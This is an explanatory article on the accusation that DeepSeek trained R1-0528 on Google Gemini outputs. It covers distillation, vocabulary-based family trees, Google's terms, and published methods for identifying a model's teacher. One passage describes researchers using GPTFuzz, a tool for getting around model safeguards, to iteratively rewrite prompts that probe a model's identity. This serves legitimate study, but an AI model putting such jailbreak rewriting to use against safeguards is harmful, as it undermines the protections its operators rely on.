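# The accusation that DeepSeek trained R1-0528 on Google Gemini outputs

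## The R1-0528 release and what DeepSeek was accused of

DeepSeek-R1-0528 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 28 May 2025. It is a reasoning model, so it writes out its intermediate working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. On 29 May the developer Sam Paech suggested that the new model sounded different from its predecessor because DeepSeek had probably switched from synthetic data, or model-written training text, produced by OpenAI's models to synthetic data produced by Google's Gemini models. Paech was suggesting that DeepSeek had trained the new model partly on one competitor's output after previously using another's. The pseudonymous creator of SpeechMap, a site that compares how models handle contentious questions, thought that the new model's traces "read like Gemini traces". The technology news site TechCrunch reported both remarks on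 3 June, which brought them to a much wider audience.

Both people were judging from the model's text, which Paech at least had experience doing. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) introduced a test of emotional intelligence in which a language model reads a dialogue and predicts how intensely the characters feel particular emotions. The test had 60 questions, and its scores had a correlation of 0.97 with scores on MMLU, a broad academic exam. The third version puts models through difficult role-plays, and another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, compares their responses in pairs for qualities such as empathy and depth of insight. These tests don't measure where a model's training data came from, but the EQ-Bench site also ranks models on creative writing, so Paech had plenty of prose from many models to compare with DeepSeek's. *Antislop* (2025), a later framework for finding and removing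 phrases that models overuse, uses creative-writing prompts from EQ-Bench. Paech's case against R1-0528 rested on the words and phrases that a model uses far more often than human writers do.

Wiggers (2025), in *DeepSeek’s updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds*, reported on 29 May that SpeechMap's creator had tested R1-0528 and found it less willing to answer questions on topics that the Chinese government considers controversial. China Media Project (2025) discussed the same tests and added that the bias toward the state's position was stronger when people asked in Chinese.

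Zvi Mowshowitz's *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* collected impressions from other users, who did not all agree. One developer noticed a "distinctly gemini 2.5 pro 0325 flavor", referring to a specific version of Google's model. Another thought many of the outputs resembled those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third argued that the writing had shifted from 4o-like to Gemini-like and that this made the accusation likely to be true. A general sense of familiarity is weak evidence of what a model was trained on if experienced users can attribute the same model's writing to different sources.

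### An update with little documentation

The first R1 came out in January 2025 and made DeepSeek famous. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek unveils update to R1 model* (2025), DeepSeek told an official group on the messaging service WeChat that it had completed a "minor trial upgrade" to the model, gave no details, and did not answer an email asking for more. Wiggers (2025), in *DeepSeek updates its R1 reasoning AI model, releases it on Hugging Face*, found no description of the new version on Hugging Face, the site where DeepSeek had put it for download, only configuration files and the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The MIT licence lets anyone run, modify or sell the model, but no one can look up in the weights what data DeepSeek trained it on.

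DeepSeek soon added a model card, a short document describing the model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* quotes the card as attributing the improvement to more computing power and "algorithmic optimization mechanisms during post-training". Post-training is the stage that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into an assistant or a reasoning model. The base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had also used for the first R1. There was almost no information about the training data. NVIDIA's catalogue entry, *deepseek-r1-0528* (2025), lists the dataset as "Undisclosed" and the collection method as a hybrid of human and automated, which could describe almost any dataset.

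Because the base model stayed the same, the change in R1's style between January and May came from post-training. This is the stage where a company would use another model's answers, if it used them. It is also where a company would apply more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it text to copy. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, scored R1-0528 at 68 on its index of seven evaluations, up from 60 for the first R1 and level with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025) credited the gains to more reinforcement learning.

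DeepSeek published its own before-and-after scores, and three give a fair idea of the claimed improvement: AIME 2025, a set of hard competition mathematics problems; GPQA Diamond, multiple-choice science questions at PhD level; and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult exam that experts wrote across many subjects. The research group Epoch AI also ran GPQA Diamond, and the digest *340 slides are all you need* had listed Epoch's evaluation by 30 May.

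| Test | First R1 (January 2025) | R1-0528 (May 2025) | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.0% | 87.5% | DeepSeek |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.5% | 17.7% | DeepSeek |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5% | 81.0% | DeepSeek |
| GPQA Diamond | 72% (±3) | 76% (±2) | Epoch AI |

DeepSeek reported an improvement of nine and a half points on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured about four. Epoch AI's thread, which Mowshowitz quotes, put Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly ahead of R1-0528 at 84% (±3). Mowshowitz was inclined to believe Epoch AI. The disagreement is a little surprising, because their scores for the first R1 were almost identical. Epoch AI later compared developers' claims with its own tests, and listed 71.5% from DeepSeek and 71.7% from its own test. Different test settings might account for the gap on R1-0528. These are all 2025 results, and other models have since passed them. NVIDIA, for instance,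 reports 87.0% on GPQA Diamond and 26.7% on Humanity's Last Exam for its Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Neither the scores nor the longer traces can show whether Gemini contributed to the improvement. The average trace on AIME problems grew from about 12,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 23,000. More reinforcement learning could have caused this, but so could training on the traces of a model that reasons at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which used 30% more tokens than R1-0528 across Artificial Analysis's tests.

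### How distillation works

Paech described a form of distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks, typically through its API, the paid interface that lets outside programs use a company's model. The developer saves each answer, along with the reasoning trace if the teacher displays one, and may discard answers that are wrong or badly formed. The developer then trains the student on what remains.

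In the plainest version the student learns to reproduce the saved text one token at a time. Call the prompt x and the teacher's text y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where each p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher had written up to that point. The loss falls whenever the student finds the teacher's actual wording more probable. Nothing in the formula separates a token that carries a step of the argument from one that belongs to a pet phrase, so the student can pick up the teacher's manner along with its method. This is why anyone would look for a teacher in a student's vocabulary in the first place.

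DeepSeek does this openly with its own models. It used the first R1's reasoning data to train six smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. Alongside R1-0528, it released an eight-billion-parameter student built the same way on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google* cites DeepSeek's figures, which put this student at 86% on the 2024 AIME problems, ten points above the original Qwen3 8B. On Artificial Analysis's index, the student beat Alibaba's own reasoning version of Qwen3 8B by only one point.

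Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528*, printed in full one of the small student's traces, produced when he asked for code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. Before writing any code, the model listed the steps, decided which way the bird should face, picked a shape for each body part and worked out coordinates. The drawing was still bad. A trace like that gives a student far more to imitate than the finished code would, because it also includes the steps that led to the code.

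For this reason companies have some motive to hide their traces. OpenAI hid those of its o1 model, though Nolan (2025) notes that o1's visible step-by-step answers might be enough to help train a rival. Gemini's traces were open. Partly for that reason, the pseudonymous commentator Teortaxes, who is generally sympathetic to DeepSeek, thought the accusation was sound. In a comment Mowshowitz quotes, Teortaxes guessed that distillation explained "some but not all" of the performance gains.

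### Where Gemini text could have come from

"Trained on Gemini outputs" can describe at least three different things, and the posts of May 2025 did not separate them.

The most serious possibility is that DeepSeek, or somebody working for it, deliberately sent Gemini a great many prompts and kept the replies as training material. Paech's phrasing suggests this, since a company that "switches" suppliers of synthetic data is making a choice. Deliberate collection should also leave the clearest evidence outside the model, because Google would have records of the accounts and the requests.

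DeepSeek could instead have used Gemini text that other people had collected and published. A well-known example, the s1K dataset, was available in January 2025. *s1* (2025) gathered 59,000 questions, obtained reasoning traces for them through Gemini's API, and selected 1,000 examples for s1K, which it released publicly and used to train a student model. Anyone who trains on s1K is training on Gemini outputs without sending Google a prompt. But s1K can't by itself explain a likeness to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google first released in late March 2025, two months after the dataset. Either DeepSeek would have needed a newer collection, or the older and newer Gemini models would have to produce similar text.

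Contamination, in which model-written text gets into training data by accident, is another possible explanation, but it fits this resemblance less well than it fits many others between models. People paste chatbot answers into forums, blogs and code repositories, and companies collect those answers when they gather web pages in bulk. But R1-0528 has the same base model as the January R1, so the pages used to train that base predate Gemini 2.5 Pro. Text from the newer Gemini could only have entered during later training, where developers generally use smaller and more carefully chosen data than a bulk web crawl. DeepSeek has not disclosed that data, so accidental contamination at that stage is possible, but it is harder to explain.

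To an outsider, all of these can look similar in a model's prose. In January 2025, when DeepSeek was suspected of training on an OpenAI model's outputs, Nolan said it could be difficult to prove exactly what DeepSeek had done without internal company data.

### What Google's terms prohibit

Distillation is a common technique and is not in itself illegal, but Google restricts it by contract. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 20 May, eight days before the release, and bar customers from using the service "to develop models that compete with the Services". They also bar attempts to reverse engineer, extract or replicate the underlying data or models, and allow access only from regions where Google offers the service. OpenAI's terms also restrict the use of its outputs for competing models.

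DeepSeek would have had to collect at least some of its data before 20 May, so earlier versions of the terms also matter. Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists two from earlier in 2025, dated 5 February and 3 April. There is no reason to think the clause on competing models was new in any of these versions. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* has the clause in the same words in both its May 2024 version and the version in force from 23 March 2026 (Google, 2026). If DeepSeek collected Gemini outputs through the API to train R1-0528, it broke Google's rules.

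The position is less clear with a public dataset. Google makes its customers responsible for their own use of generated text and "for the use of that content by anyone you share it with", which puts the responsibility on whoever published the dataset. A company that only downloaded it may never have agreed to Google's terms for that text.

Google has a weaker case under copyright, because the same terms state that it won't claim ownership of what the service generates. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, raises the wider problem that if nobody can hold copyright in AI outputs, copying them for training may not be infringement. The legal question was still open more than a year after the R1-0528 release, when Ruwitch (2026), in *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, reported on White House claims that Chinese firms were using distillation to gain an edge.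 Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard for calling it fair use when US companies train on the world's writing but a "malicious attack" when Chinese companies train on the output of those US models. The objection has force as a point about fairness, but a customer who accepts a ban on building competing models is contractually bound by it, however Google got its own data.

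Even people who cared little about the law cared whether the accusation was true, because it affected how they judged DeepSeek's abilities from R1-0528. Mowshowitz argued that distillation doesn't make the model less capable, but that a company relying on it is further behind than its releases suggest. DeepSeek might be matching models from four to eight months earlier while being a year or more behind in its ability to advance the field. Fraser Paine, another commentator in the same discussion, thought distillation made economic sense. Large companies pay hundreds of millions to generate training data, and taking it from existing models is a cheap way to keep up, which needn't stop DeepSeek from doing original work on tools or efficiency. How much this should lower anyone's opinion of DeepSeek depends on how heavily it relied on Gemini, if it did, and none of the posts estimated that.

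## What the model's vocabulary and reasoning traces showed

Paech's claim rested on a family tree of language models, based on the words they overuse, in which R1 had moved from one company's branch to another's. The software behind the tree is public, and Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* lists the steps, which require only a model's text.

The software sends every model the same kind of creative-writing prompts and saves the stories, about 100 per model in the standard example. It counts single words, then pairs and triples of words after removing very common ones such as "the" and "and". A high count means little by itself, because every novelist uses "said" a lot, so what matters is how the count compares with human writing. *Antislop* gives the comparison as a ratio,

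ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p),

where f is the frequency of a word or phrase p in each body of text. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text. The triple "heart hammered ribs", which is what remains of a longer phrase without its common words, was 1,192 times as frequent. The terms that stand out most make up the model's word profile, or "slop profile".

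### How the family tree works

Paech treats each model as a species and each overused term as a genetic trait. A model gets a 1 for each term in its profile and a 0 for each term not in it. PHYLIP, a program biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences, then searches for the tree that accounts for these values with the fewest appearances or disappearances of terms along its branches.

In this invented example, three models descend from an ancestor that overused none of six terms. O is an OpenAI model, G is a Google model, and N is a new model whose training is unknown. Two of the three must be each other's closest relatives, which gives three possible trees. Without the ancestor as a starting point, there would be only one way to join the three models.

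| Invented term | O | G | N | Changes if G and N pair | Changes if O and N pair | Changes if O and G pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flickered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| velvet | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lantern | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ozone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| marrow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 7 | 8 | 9 |

O and N share "lantern". If they are closest relatives, their common ancestor could have picked the word up once, but the other two trees require two changes. "Ozone" and "threshold" favour pairing G with N in the same way, so that tree needs one fewer change overall than the tree that pairs O with N. Without "ozone", those two trees would tie. "Flickered" doesn't affect the result because it requires one change on every tree.

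The real calculation uses far more terms and models. There are about 2.2 × 10²⁰ ways to join twenty models into a tree, so a program has to search for a good one instead of trying them all.

*Using 'Slop Forensics' to Determine Model Ancestry* (Breunig, 2025) reproduced the result on 30 May, placing the old R1 near OpenAI's models and R1-0528 near Google's Gemini family. Breunig called the switch "dramatic", but the post doesn't report the distances between the models or estimate how often a fresh batch of stories would place R1-0528 near Gemini again.

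Paech's tree measures how much models resemble each other in vocabulary, so its biological language can mislead. A true family tree would put both versions of R1 side by side because they share a base model. Distillation would pass vocabulary from one company's model to another's, and the tree gives each model only one position even if it was trained on the outputs of several others. Closeness on the tree also doesn't show which model was trained on the other's outputs, if either was. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out two months before R1-0528, so it can't have been trained on R1-0528's outputs, but both models could have been trained on data from a common source.

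### The later version of the method

In October 2025, Paech and three co-authors described a revised method in *Antislop*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Each model's profile now has 200 entries: the 120 most over-represented words, 40 pairs and 40 triples. A term must appear in stories from at least three prompts, so a hero's name repeated throughout one story doesn't count.

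The revised method also drops the ones and zeros. For each pair of models, it calculates the average difference between terms' positions in their ranked lists, then groups the models by joining the closest first. A word at the top of one list and near the bottom of another now counts as a large difference, whereas the earlier coding counted it as a match.

*Antislop* reports that profiles cluster within model families and differ between them, which is some reason to trust the approach. But models in one family share a developer and usually a lot of training data, so grouping them correctly is easier than spotting a teacher at a rival company. Testing whether the method can spot such a teacher would require experiments where the teacher is known. The paper's discussion of its tree is about a version of Gemma that the team trained to avoid overused phrases, and it draws no conclusion about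 R1-0528 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Most models overuse the same words

One objection is that many models share much of this vocabulary. *Antislop* compared the profiles of 67 models and found "flickered" in 98.5% of them, "leaned" and "muttered" each in 82.1%, and the triple "voice barely whisper" in 68.7%. One Mistral model produced that triple 62 times across 96 prompts.

Contamination could also spread such habits. For example, a new model might learn to name fantasy heroines Elara from chatbot stories on the web. Breunig noticed that the models in Paech's analysis were converging on that name, and thought shared datasets would encourage further convergence.

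The convergence also appears outside fiction. In *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*, sharmaashish cites a study in which DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described an iPhone case with the words "elevate your iPhone with our". The measured similarity was 81% between those two models and 82% between DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. If similarity alone were enough to identify whose outputs DeepSeek trained on, Qwen would be a slightly stronger candidate than OpenAI.

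I think this objection defeats any argument from a few familiar words, but it is weaker against the tree.

Under the original method, a word on every list but one requires a single change wherever the models sit on the tree, so "flickered" could not have pulled R1-0528 towards any other model. Less common terms determine a model's position. In *Antislop*, the twentieth most widely shared word was on 62.7% of lists, so at least 100 of each model's 120 words were no more common than that. Phrases were more distinctive, with the twentieth most widely shared triple on only 19.4% of lists.

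General convergence also doesn't easily explain the direction of the change. If all models are drifting towards one style, they should end up closer together, but that wouldn't obviously move one model from OpenAI's cluster to Google's in four months.

The base model was unchanged, so the cause must lie in post-training, but DeepSeek needn't have trained on Gemini text. It might have rewarded the model for a style that Google happened to favour too. Mowshowitz quotes users who found the new R1 more flattering and more "productized" than the old one, and many companies train their models to behave that way.

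### Stories are poor evidence about mathematics

DeepSeek's most impressive gains were in mathematics and science, but Paech's evidence came from fiction. *Antislop* warns that the method is domain-specific, because the phrases a model overuses in stories differ from those it overuses in professional writing. A developer could train its model on stories from another model and improve its mathematics through reinforcement learning. The word profile would look the same as if the mathematics had also come from the other model.

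In the same paper, the team trained Gemma 3 12B to prefer alternatives at the exact point where an overused phrase would begin. Its writing became more like that of human authors, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, barely changed. The three trained versions scored between 0.876 and 0.889, against 0.888 for the original. A model's position on the tree can therefore change with almost no change in its mathematical ability.

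### What readers made of the traces

Reasoning traces bear more directly on the disputed ability, but the evidence from them is people's impressions. SpeechMap's creator thought R1-0528's traces read like Gemini's. Teortaxes, in Mowshowitz's collection, found them "totally different in manner" from the old R1's, and preferred Gemini's reasoning to "early R1 mumbling". Another user, Michael Roe, asked both versions of R1 to simulate an IBM mainframe. The new version's trace was much longer and included pseudocode. It also covered the need to store the machine's internal state, which the old version had missed. Roe's comparison shows that the reasoning changed, but not that it became more like Gemini's.

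The user who thought the outputs resembled GPT-4o's found the resemblance stronger on DeepSeek's website than through its API, so how people accessed the model may have affected their impressions. This impression doesn't directly contradict the one about the traces. GPT-4o writes no reasoning trace, so the comparison can only have been with R1's final answers, and a model could answer like one competitor and reason like another. The impression is harder to reconcile with Paech's result, which also came from finished text.

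Even a close match between traces wouldn't establish where the model's ability came from, because the style of a trace and the skill behind it can have different sources. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reports that Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks people read too much into reasoning traces. In several experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully chosen traces.

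### When Gemini's full traces were visible

DeepSeek could have copied Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning only while there was some way to see it. Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced the model in *Gemini 2.5* on 25 March. A day later, Business Standard (2025) reported that the model's results included a "Show thinking" section.

Google replaced the full traces with summaries at its I/O conference, which opened on 20 May. In *Massive Regression*, posted on Google's developer forum, Ji_LingXuan complained that the detailed reasoning had vanished from AI Studio, Google's website for trying out its models, and a staff member confirmed the change. *Gemini API I/O updates* (Basu Mallick, Kilpatrick and colleagues, 2025) explained on 23 May that Google now turned the raw thoughts into a summary with headings and relevant details. The full traces had been visible for eight weeks, and R1-0528 came out eight days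 after they disappeared.

The timing therefore fits the accusation, but access to Gemini's traces was restricted. In a later reply in *Massive Regression*, Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, said Google had removed raw thoughts from the API months earlier but had left them in AI Studio for developers. Teortaxes was right that Gemini's traces were open in the sense that anyone could read them on the website, but a program couldn't request them through the paid API. The s1K dataset includes traces from an older Gemini model, obtained through the API before Google removed that access.

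To gather a large set of 2.5 Pro traces, DeepSeek would have had to use software to collect them from the website or get them from someone who had. Either would have been more trouble than using an API, but a company that builds language models could have done it. Gemini's final answers were available through the API before and after 20 May, so DeepSeek could have trained on those without the traces.

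If R1-0528 learned its reasoning style from Gemini, it more likely did so from the raw traces than from the summaries. A model trained on short notes with headings should produce something similar, but R1-0528 reasons at great length. Some users may still have had access to the raw traces after the cut-off. One person in Ji_LingXuan's thread claimed that users had already found a workaround, but declined to describe it in case Google blocked that too.

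Another person in the thread guessed that Google had hidden the traces to stop competitors from distilling them. Kilpatrick said Google hid them because very few users of the Gemini app read them. VentureBeat noted that hiding them also protects Google from imitation, which is true whatever Google's main reason was. None of this is evidence that Google had caught DeepSeek distilling the traces.

### Why DeepSeek might have done it

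Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, argued that DeepSeek had a motive to train on Gemini's outputs because it was short of chips and had plenty of money. TechCrunch quoted him in its June report. Producing good training data takes a great deal of computation, because a model has to attempt each problem, often many times, before a developer can pick out the useful answers. Buying those answers from a competitor effectively gives a company more computing power, since the computation runs on the competitor's chips.

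This makes distillation a sensible choice for DeepSeek, but the same reasoning applies to any strong model for sale and to any other company short of chips. It also explains similarities in the answers better than similarities in the reasoning traces, because in spring 2025 customers could buy Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers through the API, but not its full reasoning. One commentator quoted by Mowshowitz suggested that DeepSeek had switched from OpenAI's models because OpenAI's efforts to prevent distillation had worked. This assumes that DeepSeek had been using OpenAI's models.

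Teortaxes attributed only some of the improvement to distillation, and the rest to DeepSeek having had more time. In this account, DeepSeek had rushed out the January R1 as a preview with little post-training, and R1-0528 was the product it would have released had it waited. The update fixed several weaknesses listed in DeepSeek's R1 paper, such as ignoring the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model. Kalomaze, another user who admired the new model, argued that training on another model's text never produces a good model without reinforcement learning as well. If that is right, Gemini's outputs could have given DeepSeek a better starting point, but DeepSeek would still have had to do much of the training itself.

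## Whether a model's teacher can be identified from its outputs

Paech's inference works only if a student model keeps enough of its teacher's style for an outsider to recognise. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026 on models whose teachers they knew. Their results are fairly encouraging, but no published study appears to have tested R1-0528 against Gemini.

### What a model calls itself

The crudest clue is a model getting its own name wrong. In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT, which made it look as if DeepSeek had trained the model on OpenAI's outputs.

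In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) turned this clue into a test. They began with 50 prompts and used GPTFuzz, a program for getting around a model's safeguards, to keep rewriting the ones that worked. GPT-4o mini then judged whether the answers contradicted the facts about who made the model. V3, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen-Max gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none.

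V3 claimed to be another known system in 25% of attempts, and the first R1 did so in 29%. When the team counted only cases where the answer contained an identity-related word and the prompt contained none, the figures fell to 7% and 5%. So many of the wrong names had probably come from the prompts.

The team also had a language model rate how closely each system's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail, from 1 to 5. V3 scored 4.10, close to the 4.24 of another version of GPT-4o, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63. But on a simple measure of shared word pairs, V3 scored 0.220, barely above Llama's 0.213 and below Mistral Large 2's 0.244.

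A wrong name can also come from contamination. Many web pages include conversations in which ChatGPT introduces itself, and a model trained on those pages learns that an AI asked for its name usually answers "ChatGPT". Lee and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B claimed another identity in 28.8% of attempts, against 8.2% for the version that Meta had trained as an assistant. The figures for Qwen 2.5 72B were 21.1% and zero. They took this to mean that base models are more distilled, but base models learn mostly from text collected in bulk, so contamination explains the difference at least as well.

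The test can also miss real distillation, because a developer can delete the teacher's name from the training data or later train the student to give its own name. The name a model gives itself is therefore weaker evidence than its style, which is much harder to remove from the data.

### Finding the teacher from text alone

*Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) found that models differ slightly but consistently in how often they use particular words and grammatical forms, and that models in the same family often share these patterns. This leaves open whether a model trained on the outputs of another family picks up that family's patterns.

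The closest controlled test of Paech's reasoning is by Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text from the suspect and from a set of candidate teachers. It replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "let me compute" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, and counts runs of three to five of these labels. It then measures how far the suspect's answers are from each candidate's typical pattern. The score for a suspect S and a candidate T is

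Z(S, T) = average over prompts of [dᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T),

where dᵢ is the distance on prompt i, μᵢ is the average distance of the other candidates from T on that prompt, and σ is the spread of those distances. A low score means the suspect is closer to T than the other candidates usually are. This correction deals with much of the objection that all models share a style, because a candidate that resembles everyone gets no credit for resembling the suspect. If the best two candidates are too close together, SCOUT names neither.

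The team tested SCOUT on two groups of 19 small student models, each trained on the outputs of one of three known teachers. It identified the teacher for 18 of the 19 students trained on mathematics problems and 15 of the 19 trained on conversations. When the team removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named one of the others. It also identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 public models that various groups had built from two of DeepSeek's R1-distilled students, even though ten of them had gone through further reward-based or self-play training without any more text from R1.

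Another experiment is directly relevant to R1's apparent move from OpenAI's style to Google's. Jang and colleagues took models trained on one teacher's outputs and trained them further on 800 answers from a different teacher. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 of 36 cases after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. By the end of a similar experiment, SCOUT could no longer identify the first teacher better than chance, even when the second was removed from the candidates.

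This makes Paech's explanation more plausible. In these experiments, the old teacher's style remained recognisable after reinforcement learning, but training on a modest amount of another model's text quickly replaced it. DeepSeek did far more reinforcement learning, which might have changed R1's style more. But if a few hundred answers can redirect a small model's style, we can infer very little from a strong resemblance about how much Gemini text DeepSeek used.

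SCOUT's accuracy also fell sharply when the candidates included models related to the true teacher, so it might not distinguish Gemini 2.5 Pro from an earlier Gemini or from another company's model trained on Gemini's outputs.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) included Gemini in *Who's Behind the Text?*. They trained three variants of a small language model, one each to predict text from GPT, Claude and Gemini. They then attributed each new text to the model family whose variant predicted it best, after adjusting for how well each variant predicts text from unrelated models. Using only the final answers of six public student models with documented teachers, they identified all six teachers correctly. The results for the two Gemini students are shown here with those for several other models.

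| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Texts that none of the three variants explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, taught by Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4.7 | 92.2% | 7.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Falcon3-7B-Instruct | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |

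Both DeepSeek models came after R1-0528, and neither resembles the known Gemini students. V3.2's even split could come from several teachers or from no particular one. Falcon3, which has no reported distillation from these companies, has a similar split, although most of its texts resembled none of the three. A high score is also hard to interpret. Grok-4.7's 92.2% is as high as the scores of the known GPT students, but xAI has reported no GPT teacher.

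Gemini was also hard to recognise across versions. In a separate test with five model families, Ko and colleagues trained their method on the oldest version of each and tested it on newer ones. It misattributed 32.5% of the newer Gemini texts to Claude, and 52.5% when the subject matter changed as well. A test of R1-0528 would therefore need text from the Gemini version that DeepSeek is accused of using.

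### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Because R1-0528's weights are public, anyone who can run the model can measure its loss on a passage from Gemini. This is a more direct test than any based on the model's writing, since distillation lowers a student's loss on its teacher's text.

On its own this number is misleading, because some text is easy for every model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, dealt with this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same family. For a passage y written by a candidate teacher in answer to a prompt x, the score is

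f = ℓ_earlier(x, y) − ℓ_suspect(x, y),

where ℓ is the average loss per token. The candidate whose text has improved most is the likeliest teacher. These invented figures show why the comparison matters.

| Source of the passages | Loss under the earlier model | Loss under the suspect | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Candidate B | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

The suspect model predicts A's text better than B's, but so did its earlier version. The large improvement between the two versions was on B's text, so the method identifies B as the teacher.

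The team trained small student models on outputs from three known teachers and kept the 19 that had improved on their base models. The method identified the right teacher out of four candidates for all 19. Using raw probability without the earlier model gave the wrong teacher for every student of two of the three teachers. The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The method also identified R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of six students that DeepSeek had distilled and of s1.1-32B, which other researchers had trained on R1's traces.

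Determining whether a model had been distilled at all was harder than picking the most likely teacher. It requires a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate must be, and the right threshold varied a lot between teachers. When the team set the threshold using other students of the same teachers, it detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false identifications. When the true teacher was absent from both the candidates and the data used to set the threshold, the team wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. Nobody has published a threshold for Gemini.

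The method also depended on the teacher's full reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers, its accuracy on R1's students fell from 100% to zero. Ko and colleagues showed that methods examining the student's own final answers can still work, but measuring the probability a student assigns to its teacher's text seems to require the traces.

The team applied the method to the first R1, with the much older DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the earlier model. OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers, which somewhat supports Paech's belief that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's outputs before switching to Gemini's. In a second check, the team looked for o1's habit of using unusual characters and found a gap more than ten times as large as in students it had deliberately trained on o1. A gap that large might be due as much to the differences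 between R1 and such an old reference model as to o1. The team called these results preliminary and did not include Gemini among the candidates.

### How alike models become without distillation

Paech's tree places every model next to some neighbour, even one whose developer never used a competitor's text. Judging whether R1-0528's closeness to Gemini is suspicious requires knowing how close it would have been without training on Gemini outputs.

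*Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) measured this in a small experiment. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the suspect models came from Llama-3.2-3B. Chen and Du trained 50 comparison models on the teacher's reasoning and another 50 on reference answers that didn't come from the teacher. The two groups were otherwise the same, so the second group shows how well a model can predict the teacher's text without having learned from it.

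For each of 500 questions, they calculated how much better the suspect's result fitted the distilled group than the independent group, and added these up into a single score. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (M + 1),

where M is the number of independent models and k is how many of them scored at least as high as the suspect. If none of the 50 did, p is 1/51, or just under 0.02. At a significance level of 0.02, the test caught every distilled suspect (a true positive rate of 1.0) and cleared every independent one. It needed the whole set of questions to do this. On a single question, a distilled model outscored an independent one only about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a good reason to distrust judgements based on one striking phrase or trace.

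*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also uses unrelated models as a baseline to test whether one model derives from another. Across more than 600 models, the test identified 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive findings were correct. Copying a model's weights differs from training on its outputs, but detecting either requires a baseline.

Chen and Du had an easier problem than anyone investigating DeepSeek would. They knew how their suspect models had been trained, used the same procedure to train the comparison models, and took their questions from the suspect models' training data. Their independent models learned from reference answers instead of another reasoning model's traces, so the experiment doesn't show that the test could distinguish a model trained on Gemini's outputs from one trained on the outputs of another reasoning model, such as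 o1.

### What a test of R1-0528 would need

Half of what a good test requires is already public. The January R1 is well suited to be the earlier model in the comparison, because it has the same base as R1-0528 and DeepSeek released the weights of both. It would probably work better than the base model, since in one check by Rawat and colleagues, using an untrained base as the reference cut accuracy from 100% to zero for one of two teachers. A well-funded university group could afford the hardware, since Rawat and colleagues ran R1 on eight Nvidia H200 chips.

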